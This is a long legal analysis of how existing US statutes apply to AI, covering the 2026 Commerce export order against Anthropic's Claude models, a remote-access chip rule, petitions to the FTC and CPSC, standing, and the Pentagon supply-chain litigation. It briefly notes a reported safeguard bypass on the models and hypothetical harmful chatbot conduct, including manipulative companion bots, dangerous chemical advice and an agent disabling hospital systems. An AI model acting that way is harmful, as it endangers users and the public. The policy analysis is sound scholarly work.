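When a model answers a user, the company clearly sends the user something, but it is less clear whether the answer counts as technology. Rozenshtein thinks some answers arguably do, if they contain information necessary to develop or use other items that export law controls, such as software for cyberattacks. Advice on clearing a blocked drain might also be information necessary to use something, but the department doesn't require a licence to export ordinary drain cleaner, so it would have no reason to require one for the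 advice. This theory therefore supports controlling some answers but does not by itself justify cutting off every foreign user.

Access to a hosted model is the hardest to fit into the Act. A customer in Canada can send the model requests, most of which will be harmless, but she does not see its weights, design or source code.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This included making the models available to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited section 4817 and a regulation on exports that might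 reach foreign military intelligence.

A reported way to bypass the models' safeguards had prompted the order, but the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated the problem, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, so the government reluctantly turned to export law. He accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

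Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow problem with minor consequences, and that other companies' public models shared it. The government reportedly did not plan to impose similar controls on those models. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February. The public record does not show which account of the safeguards is right. But if comparable models did have the same weakness, a control on one company would have done little to protect anyone.

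Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Americans lost access too, although their use of a model within the United States is not an export and the order did not forbid it. The order worked like a domestic ban only because Anthropic had no system for checking customers' nationality when they signed up.

The department eased the order on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a second letter, in which Lutnick wrote that there were now adequate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. These partners no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. The exemption explicitly covered deemed exports, which confirms that the department regarded use of the model as a kind of export. Mayer Brown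 notes that the letter did not exempt anyone from the licence requirement for Fable 5. On the same day, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It apparently did so without any order.

On 30 June the department withdrew the June 12 order altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

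EPA took more than ten years to go from a petition to its first greenhouse gas standards, whereas the Commerce Department removed two leading AI models from the market by letter in one evening. That speed is evidence against the view that existing law is too slow for AI. However, the department published no standard that a model had to meet, so other developers could not tell from the episode what would prompt a similar letter.

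### The customer that sued

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, the company sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

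MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's argument that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. A week later the government withdrew the order. No ruling has been reported since, and it is unclear whether the case is still open. The court may well decide that there is no longer an order to cancel, though Legion could reply that the department might send another letter at any time.

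The case would have faced another obstacle anyway, because the Act exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court. Anthropic also had practical reasons not to sue. It wanted its models back quickly. Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* reports that when Legion sued, Anthropic, which is not a party, referred to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter. A company that will need the department's permission again has a strong incentive to negotiate, so courts may rarely give letters like this one a full hearing.

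### The case for the order

Rozenshtein called the government's legal position plausible on its face, though he wrote before the letter became public. If some of a model's answers would be controlled technology and the company's filters cannot reliably block them, the department could argue that it has to stop all foreign use, since nobody knows in advance which conversation will produce such an answer. This argument depends on how well the filters work, which the government and Anthropic disputed.

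The department could also point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If a foreign user can extract much of what makes a model valuable just by using it, the difference between using the model and receiving it becomes less clear.

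The wording of the Act helps the government a little. Congress wrote that "export" *includes* the acts it lists, which leaves room for others. But the department's own regulation uses *means* instead, which limits the term to the acts listed. A court would normally hold the department to its regulation, so the department would probably have to change it before relying on the Act's wider definition.

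The department may have a better argument under a regulation it added in December 2024, which requires the same licence for a software key as for the program it lets someone use. Foreign customers of a hosted model need a login or an access code, which the department could try to treat as a key. The argument is uncertain because the drafters were probably thinking of programs that customers install on their own computers, but the regulation comes closer than the definition of "release" to describing what Anthropic's customers receive.

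The government can argue that the risk addressed by the military intelligence regulation extends beyond hostile countries. The regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion, and a user in a friendly country could pass access to a model, or its answers, to someone in China. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives the finding of risk some factual basis.

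### The case against it

The most serious objection comes from the department's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it remotely, as long as it does not transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown says that companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the department's website when the order came out. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), adds that the department's position assumed users could not download the program and did not get a licence key.

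Judges would give some weight to the department's consistent view, which here favours Anthropic's customers. The department could change its position, but a confidential letter to one company is a poor way to overturn advice that a whole industry had followed for 17 years.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, makes the most detailed case against the order. The regulations define release as something that reveals technology, and the department explained when it adopted this definition in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" was not enough. Using Fable reveals no more of its inner workings than using a search engine reveals of the search company's code.

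The essay answers the argument from distillation by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the chance of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should do so for access to a model. This is persuasive as a reading of the regulations but less so as policy, because distillation may be far more practical than reverse engineering, and the department could write a rule that reflects the difference.

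The letter also did not fit the theory about answers, because Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models without identifying any dangerous category of answer or any controlled item that the answers might help someone build. Mayer Brown makes a similar point.

Both legal grounds he cited have further problems. The military intelligence regulation concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The risk of diversion might justify controls on some users elsewhere, but the order applied to every foreign national. It is hard to believe that the department had evidence of such a risk for Canadian programmers in general. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on this ground "without precedent".

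Section 4817 allows interim controls on technologies that the government has identified through the process Congress set. The department sent its letter without warning, so a challenger could argue that it had skipped identification and public comment. The department's best reply would be that it had already flagged AI as an emerging technology, as Cremean notes. But a general reference to AI is probably not specific enough to support a control on two named products.

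One of the weaker objections is the Harvard essay's suggestion that Anthropic could rely on an exception for software a company has already made widely available. The exception is aimed at things people can obtain, and although Anthropic had made Fable widely available to use, it had never published the weights.

The regulations' definition of technology mentions "models", but the word appears to have meant something like an engineering model. Mayer Brown traces it back to at least 1996, well before anyone was writing export rules for systems like Claude. A lawyer could still quote it in support of the order, but a matching word is not enough if it was written with a different meaning. The Supreme Court's reading of "any air pollutant" was convincing because carbon dioxide is a substance in the ordinary sense that Congress intended.

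The department probably went beyond its own regulations when it treated ordinary use of a hosted model as an export, though it could lawfully have required a licence to send the weights abroad. Amending the definition of release might fix some of the problems, but a court would then have to decide whether the Act permits the change, which is less certain. The government's best chance would be a rule about defined categories of dangerous answers, because a company actually sends those to its users.

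Rozenshtein does not conclude that existing law is enough. If the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, he wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block models that present unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A critic of the order and the company it affected both accept some version of this power, but want a statute to define it.

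### Does the Remote Access Security Act prove that the power was missing?

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The Commerce Department did not regard cloud computing services as exports at that time, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The text the House approved, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would let the department control remote access as well. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

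Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that the department lacked this power. Mayer Brown says the bill reflects legislators' judgment that the department needs more authority. Several sponsors said this too. Senator McCormick's office (2025) said the department "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI models on American chips remotely. In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's author, Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls do not apply to remote access. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that the law does not "explicitly" cover it.

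The Supreme Court rejected a similar inference in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, when it held that later Congresses' failure to limit carbon dioxide was not evidence of what an earlier Congress had meant. By that reasoning, the views of House members in 2026 are weak evidence of what Congress meant by "export" in 2018. Legislators often support a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have. The Senate has not passed this bill, which went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, and appears to still be there. A July article on Senator Banks's website, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), named three other chip bills that were likely to join the annual defence bill, but not this one.

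A court could still count the proposed Remote Access Security Act against the government under the major questions doctrine, as *West Virginia v. EPA* did with rejected proposals for carbon trading. But Congress has not rejected the bill, and most of the House voted for it. Because the bill would give the Commerce Department more power, it would be strange to treat that vote as a sign that Congress wants to limit the department's authority.

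A better historical argument against the order does not depend on the bill. When Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, the department had been telling companies in advisory opinions for nine years that remote use was not an export. The Act's definition of "export" is very close to the one in the regulations. If Congress knew how the department understood the word, it may have adopted that understanding. Like the argument that defeated the FDA in the tobacco case, this one relies on a statute that Congress enacted. But advisory opinions are fairly obscure, and there may be little evidence that anyone in Congress had them in mind.

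If the bill became law, it would settle most of the dispute for the future. House members talked mainly about chips, but the bill covers any "item", and a hosted model is software. A court that read the bill as Stevens read the Clean Air Act would probably apply it to Fable, whatever the sponsors had in mind. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

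### A licence for the chips

On 19 November 2026 the department took a different approach to remote access with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect before the public could comment. The rule concerns Chinese and other companies that cannot buy advanced American chips but rent computing power from data centres that can. One supporter of the House bill had argued in January that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

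The rule requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer the chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. It covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule does not define renting out a computer as an export. The department decides on licence applications case by case.

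Suppose an American supplier wants to ship chips to a data centre in Norway that will rent most of them to a company from Shenzhen. Before the rule, the supplier might have needed no licence, because Norway is a friendly country and remote use did not count. Now the supplier needs a licence for the shipment itself. Shipping chips to Norway is plainly an export, and the Act has long let the department consider who will use an item and for what.

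According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' computing power. This is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022. The rule adds together data centres that work as a single system, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

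The rule has exceptions and additions:

- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts, do not need the new licence. The department considers them a smaller threat.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, because the department thinks chips are more likely to be diverted from there.
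- Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the requirement for those five countries if they meet reporting conditions.

The rule also covers data centres that change their customers later. If the Norwegian operator first serves a local university and then rents the same chips to the company from Shenzhen, it will need a licence at that point. The statute supports this fairly well, because it defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's "end-use or end user". Taking on a new client arguably changes the end use, even if the operator could say that it is still the user.

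The department has a weaker legal case against data centres that were already serving such companies when the rule came out. It gave them 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". These cases may involve no new shipment or change of use, so it isn't obvious which act needs the licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the department's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. However, the threat concerns future shipments, which the department does have the power to restrict.

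The contrast with the June order is useful for anyone applying an old statute to AI. Both times, the government worried about what foreigners could do remotely with American technology. In June it stretched the word "export" to cover that use, whereas in November it controlled an ordinary export and made the remote use a reason to refuse permission. The Wiley alert finds that the rule materially narrows the department's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

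This method works only when something physical has to cross a border. If a Chinese company rents chips in a Virginia data centre, nobody has exported them, so the November rule apparently gives the department no licence to withhold. It doesn't help with a hosted model either, because Anthropic can serve a customer in another country without shipping anything there. The Remote Access Security Act would still add to existing law in both cases.

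### Model weights after the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also removed the only general federal control on model weights. The Biden administration had introduced this control in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list. The Diffusion Rule would also have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country group. The control on weights did not apply to open-weight models, as Reddie notes, because nobody can practically contain weights once they are published.

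The control extended well beyond American companies. Under the text that remained in the regulations until November, weights produced abroad could fall under American law if the data centre that produced them used certain controlled chips. The control also covered versions that were later fine-tuned or compressed. This is very different from controlling shipments of physical goods, but the department justified it on the basis of the American technology in the chips.

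The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". The provisions stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. When the department wanted to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, the only published control on frontier model weights was therefore one it had said it would not enforce. Even if enforced, that control would not have stopped customers from using a hosted model.

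The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule resembles EPA's withdrawal of the endangerment finding. In both cases, a new administration removed a control although Congress had not changed the statute. But EPA now argues that it never had the power to regulate greenhouse gases, while the Commerce Department objected to the Diffusion Rule as bad policy. A future administration that wants to control model weights will therefore not face a recent official claim that the Act excludes them.

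The Commerce Department could start with a category it created in 2012 for items not yet on its control list. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* explains that the department can use this category to control software or technology that gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. Mayer Brown suggests publishing technical thresholds for AI models there, so that every developer would know which abilities concern the government. That would be fairer than sending a secret letter to one company. But a control that covered only models with private weights could be counterproductive, because developers could escape it by publishing the weights.

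## Forcing an agency to act and challenging it when it does

Nobody outside the government can make the Commerce Department publish standards for AI models, and a company that disliked the department's standards would find them hard to challenge. The argument for relying on existing law needs agencies to be easier to push than this. Its fifth premise is that someone can make an agency act if it would rather not. That worked with EPA in 2007 mainly because the Clean Air Act turned a finding of danger into a duty, and the statutes that might cover AI are written differently:

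| Power | Wording | What remains optional |
|---|---|---|
| EPA standards for new vehicles | "shall by regulation prescribe" | Little, once EPA finds danger |
| FTC complaints | "shall issue", if a case appears to be in the public interest | Whether a case is in the public interest |
| FTC rules on unfair practices | "may prescribe" | Whether to make a rule at all |
| Product safety standards and recalls | "may promulgate", "may order" | Whether to act at all |
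| Export controls | The President "shall control" exports | Which items need a licence |

The FTC's summary of its powers uses "may" for complaints. The FTC Act uses "shall", but the Commission decides what the public interest requires, so the result is much the same. Export law also uses "shall", but that doesn't help someone who wants a licence requirement for a particular model, because the government chooses what to put on the list.

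### Asking for a suit or a rule

The leading case on refusals to enforce is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners in Texas and Oklahoma asked the FDA to stop the use of certain drugs for lethal injection because the agency had not approved them for that purpose. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges could not review its decision. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that an agency, like a prosecutor, has to weigh its chances of winning and its limited staff when choosing cases. He added that an agency that does nothing is not using its power against anyone's liberty or property.

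Courts therefore presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce. Congress can overcome the presumption by giving the agency guidelines to follow. The Court left open whether courts can review a refusal based only on the agency's belief that it has no jurisdiction, or a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning the agency's duties. Neither possibility is likely to help the customer whose chatbot told them to mix bleach with acid if the FTC decides that other cases matter more.

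A request for a rule gets a little more attention. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, any interested person may petition for one, and an agency that refuses must promptly give its reasons. But there is no general deadline for an answer, and EPA took nearly four years to answer the greenhouse gas petition. A petitioner can sue over unreasonable delay, but judges consider the agency's other priorities. When they do intervene, they usually order the agency only to make a decision, without dictating the outcome.

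Courts review denials of rulemaking petitions very lightly, as the Supreme Court stressed in 2007. *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987) is one of the rare cases in which the challengers won. The Agriculture Department had refused to tighten its rules on devices, such as chains, that trainers fasten to the legs of show horses. A study it had commissioned suggested that some of the devices it allowed were harmful, but the department barely explained why it kept its rules despite the study. The D.C. Circuit sent the matter back for a better explanation or a new rule, but did not require the department to ban anything.

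### Standing

A challenger also needs standing. It must itself have suffered, or imminently face, a concrete injury caused by the defendant's conduct, and a ruling must be likely to reduce that injury.

Massachusetts qualified to sue in 2007 because it owned coastal land that rising seas threatened. Justice Stevens also wrote that Congress had provided a right to challenge EPA's refusal in court, and that someone with such a right does not have to meet the usual standards for how soon the harm will come or how much a ruling would help. He added that a state deserves "special solicitude" because, on joining the Union, it gave up powers it might otherwise use to protect its territory, such as negotiating treaties.

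Chief Justice Roberts dissented on standing, and the three other dissenters joined him. He found no basis in earlier cases for giving states an easier test, and he thought a harm to "humanity at large" was not the sort of particular injury that courts can remedy. The state's forecast of lost land by 2100 relied on a model of coastal elevation whose error could be as large as the predicted rise in sea level. Accepting such a forecast, he wrote, made the requirement of imminent harm "utterly toothless".

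The Court has since moved towards Roberts's view without overruling the decision. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana complained that the federal government was arresting too few immigrants, which raised their spending on prisons and services. Eight justices agreed that the states could not sue. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five, warned judges to be careful with state suits over indirect costs, because almost any federal policy affects state budgets. Justice Gorsuch suggested that lower courts leave special solicitude "on the shelf". But states can still sue over a direct loss. A week later, the Court let Missouri challenge the student debt relief plan because a public corporation the state had created would lose about $44 million a year in fees.

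*United States v. Texas* also gives some help to petitioners. Kavanaugh distinguished *Massachusetts v. EPA* because it concerned the denial of a petition that a statute authorised, not a choice about enforcement. A state that wants an AI agency to act should therefore petition it to make a rule rather than ask it to sue.

For AI, standing depends heavily on the harm:

- A teenager who currently uses a dangerous companion chatbot has a good claim. A family whose child has already died has suffered far more, but a rule would only prevent future injuries, so the family would have to show that it still faces a risk.
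- A large consumer group might rely on statistics. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit accepted a lifetime risk of skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000, because the group had nearly half a million members and two to four of them would probably fall ill. Test results for a chatbot could support the same calculation, although later decisions from that court have been less generous.
- A state whose hospital computers an AI agent has disabled can point to its repair bill, and would have to show that another attack is likely.
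- Someone who fears that a model will help a terrorist make a pathogen shares that fear with everyone else and can't say how likely it is. A court would probably call the injury speculative.

The comparison with greenhouse gases is weakest in the pathogen case. Massachusetts could show that its shoreline was already receding. People who want the government to prevent an AI catastrophe want it to act before there is any equivalent evidence of harm.

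### A petition about companion chatbots

Suppose Minnesota asks the FTC for a rule barring companion chatbots from telling users under 18 "I'm in love with you" or begging them not to log off. The state submits medical records, with names removed, and transcripts.

The FTC could take years to reply. If it refuses, it could plausibly say that it has not finished studying the industry, that it prefers to bring individual cases, or that the evidence doesn't yet show the practice to be prevalent. The Supreme Court rejected EPA's policy reasons in 2007, but Congress wrote that the FTC "may" make rules, so similar reasons from the FTC are much more likely to survive in court.

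Minnesota would then have to prove standing in a federal trial court. It could cite what it spends on psychiatric care for children, but the government would call this the sort of indirect cost that failed to establish standing in *United States v. Texas*. Minnesota also can't sue the federal government simply on behalf of its residents. It would help to have the parents of a 15-year-old who still uses one of the apps join the suit.

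If the judge reached the merits, the FTC would very likely win. It would lose only if it had ignored important evidence or made a legal mistake, such as claiming that the FTC Act cannot apply to chatbots. A sensible agency lawyer would leave that claim out. Even if Minnesota won, the FTC could refuse again with a better explanation.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission is a worse choice for a chatbot in a browser, which probably isn't an "article", but Minnesota could ask it for a rule on AI toys. Its statute is slightly more helpful to petitioners, because the Commission must answer within a reasonable time and can't deny a petition by pointing to a voluntary standard that industry has yet to write. Peter Feldman has said that the agency has no authority over emotional harm. That is a legal question Minnesota could put to a judge, who would owe Feldman's view no deference.

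The product safety law once went much further. Under the 1972 Act, if the commission denied a petition or failed to decide it within 120 days, the petitioner could sue. A petitioner who proved to a judge that the product was unreasonably dangerous could get an order requiring the commission to start making a rule. This provision was a good example of Scalia's point that Congress knows how to force a decision, but Congress repealed it in 1981. Premise 5 is therefore false for both commissions in most cases. Minnesota would do better to sue the chatbot companies under its own consumer law.

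### Challenging an export order

Export law is even less open to outsiders. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's work under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption removes the right to petition for a rule, the general duty to invite comments, and the ordinary right to ask a court whether a decision was arbitrary or contrary to law.

A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, since courts do not assume that Congress meant to block such claims. For example, if the department forbade a developer to publish model weights, the developer could cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. The argument would be harder to make for weights, because programmers don't use them to explain ideas to one another, as they do with source code.

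A company can also argue that the department went entirely beyond its powers, but this is very hard to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that export law did not let the department blacklist it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. It held that, because of the exemption, the company had to show that the department had violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory". In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

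This would have been a serious problem for Legion LegalTech's suit over the June order. The best argument against the order is that using a hosted model does not "release" its technology. A court might well accept that argument in an ordinary case against an agency, but it concerns the best reading of a definition, and Congress never clearly prohibited the department from reading it differently. The end of deference to agencies might not help the company much either, because the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the Administrative Procedure Act's instructions to judges, and export decisions are exempt from them.

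The remaining option is to disobey the letter and argue in the resulting penalty case that there was no export. Few executives will want to try this, because wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

### Two rulings on one AI company

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how closely judges examine national security claims about an AI company when they do review them. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses", and it refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two different statutes. No court had interpreted either statute before, according to Lawfare, and no American company was known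 to have been designated under either.

Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim in the California case (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found that it had very little evidence. Its whole justification was a four-page memo that the Pentagon wrote after taking two of the three disputed actions. The government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

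Two facts weakened the remaining claim, that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude, which makes little sense for a suspected saboteur, and officials kept negotiating with it after the designation. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She rejected the separate claim that the President had exceeded his powers.

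The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the statute in that case defines the risk partly as the possibility that someone may "manipulate" a system to "deny" or disrupt its operation. (CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court.) Anthropic said the definition meant sabotage by hostile actors. The majority held that no bad motive was necessary, because the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*".

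Anthropic also said it could not switch off a deployed model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the opinion, the judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. They did not require Hegseth to look for a narrower solution. On free speech, they found that he had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

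The judges disagreed partly because the cases were different. The statute at issue in California defines risk more narrowly, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of it. Lin was also ruling on the President's government-wide ban and on Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which are much harder to defend as purchasing decisions. The judges also differed in how willing they were to doubt the government's account of its motives, and Lin had the better evidence on that point, since Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

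The D.C. Circuit's recent ruling used the same method as *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The judges read broad words literally, although the usual worry about supply chains is foreign espionage. But here that wording let the government penalise Anthropic for keeping limits on what its AI could do. In a dissent quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson objected that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

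On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed several rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

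### Free speech and Section 230

If Minnesota somehow got the FTC to issue a rule on companion chatbots, the companies would argue that the rule violated the First Amendment. No statute can authorise an agency to violate the Constitution, so the breadth of the ban on unfair practices would not help the FTC defend against that claim.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech, and the judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to call them speech at that stage of the case. The companies can argue that their engineers decide how the model should respond and that users have a right to receive information, so they don't have to claim that a machine has rights.

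If that argument succeeds, a rule against particular messages has to be necessary to serve a compelling interest. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors under this test. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it applied a less demanding test and let Texas require age checks on sexual websites. An age check for sexually explicit chatbots would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving, while a ban on chatbots declaring love would be hard to defend. A ban on chatbots begging children not to log off falls in between, since the FTC could call the begging a sales tactic.

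False advertising gets no such protection, so the FTC's ordinary deception cases are much less vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. The Commission's proposal on AI accuracy is more vulnerable, because the agency would have to decide when a model's political answers had become ideological distortion.

Congress could amend Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, but an agency cannot waive it. It protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, whether the FTC or a private plaintiff brings the civil suit. A service loses this protection for content it helped create.

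A chatbot usually composes a new answer, so its developer probably counts as a creator. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a website that sold private telephone records lost its Section 230 defence because it had paid outside researchers to obtain the records. The developer is in a better position if the chatbot only repeats a stranger's forum post word for word.

It is also awkward for a company to defend an answer as its own expression under the First Amendment while attributing the same answer to somebody else under Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them.

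### The President and the commissions

Congress designed the FTC and the product safety commission to be partly independent, so the President could remove a commissioner only for causes such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats anyway. The administration told one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Two months later he removed the three Democrats at the product safety commission, and in July the Supreme Court let those removals take effect while the case continued. After another commissioner left in August, Feldman was solely in charge of a commission that Congress had designed for five members.

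On 29 June 2026 the Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the limit on removing FTC commissioners is unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 precedent about the same agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss those who run an agency that exercises it. The majority reasoned that an agency does so when it makes binding rules, decides cases or sues people for the government. The Court ruled only on the FTC, but the product safety commission does all of these things too, so its commissioners' protections against removal are very unlikely to survive.

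This changes nothing for EPA and the Commerce Department, because presidents could always dismiss their heads. But anyone who relies on the two commissions' discretion over AI is now relying on the President's. The FTC had already cited the President's AI plans when it dropped the Rytr order. A commissioner who pursued an AI company that the White House favoured would now risk being fired for it.

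The same control could make the agencies more active. A President worried about AI could replace the commissioners and have their successors open investigations within weeks, though new rules would still have to go through the usual procedures.

Justice Gorsuch, concurring, and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given such agencies so much power if it had known the President would control them. The open-ended ban on unfair practices is an obvious example. Congress could still narrow the FTC's powers or require more votes for certain actions, but Gorsuch expects presidents to veto any bill that takes power away from them.

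## What existing statutes do not provide

Some AI harms fall outside federal law altogether. Others fall under a statute that gives the agency no suitable way to deal with them. In the accident with the chatbot and the chlorine gas, for example, the FTC Act covers the company, but the FTC can do little more than order it to stop.

For other risks, it is hard to find any statute that applies. Suppose a developer uses a dangerous new model only inside its own data centre in Virginia, to write code for the next model. It hasn't sold a product, exported anything or misled a customer, so the FTC, the CPSC and the Commerce Department have little basis to act until something goes wrong. The law also leaves a gap when a developer publishes a model's weights, because export controls generally do not apply to software that anyone may freely copy, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. If a terrorist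 uses the weights to design a pathogen, prosecutors can charge the terrorist, but the developer may have broken no federal law.

Congress could improve some enforcement tools with a short amendment to an old statute. For example, it could restore the power to recover victims' money, as Ferguson wants. To fill the gaps in coverage, it would have to give AI developers new duties, which is what most people mean by an AI law.

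### The 2024 survey of existing powers

The Institute's survey asked which existing powers could help the government track and license advanced chips and frontier models. It ranked eleven groups of powers by how useful they were likely to be. These five came first:

| Power | What the government could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demand reports from developers, or steer scarce chips to companies that meet conditions | Presidents have mostly used the Act to increase production |
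| Export controls | Require licences to send chips or models abroad | Published software is generally exempt |
| Emergency powers | Make business with foreigners depend on safety checks | The emergency must come at least partly from abroad |
| Conditions on federal money | Require contractors to pass tests and audits | A company can turn the money down |
| FTC Act | Sue careless developers and study the industry | The FTC has little experience of national security |

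The other six were foreign investment reviews, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright, antitrust, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the rules on handling dangerous germs. The Institute deliberately included weak candidates. The biological weapons ban, for instance, applies to people who "knowingly" help make one. A developer that releases a general-purpose model rarely knows that a particular customer wants a biological weapon, and the government has never used the ban to block a technology that also has legitimate uses.

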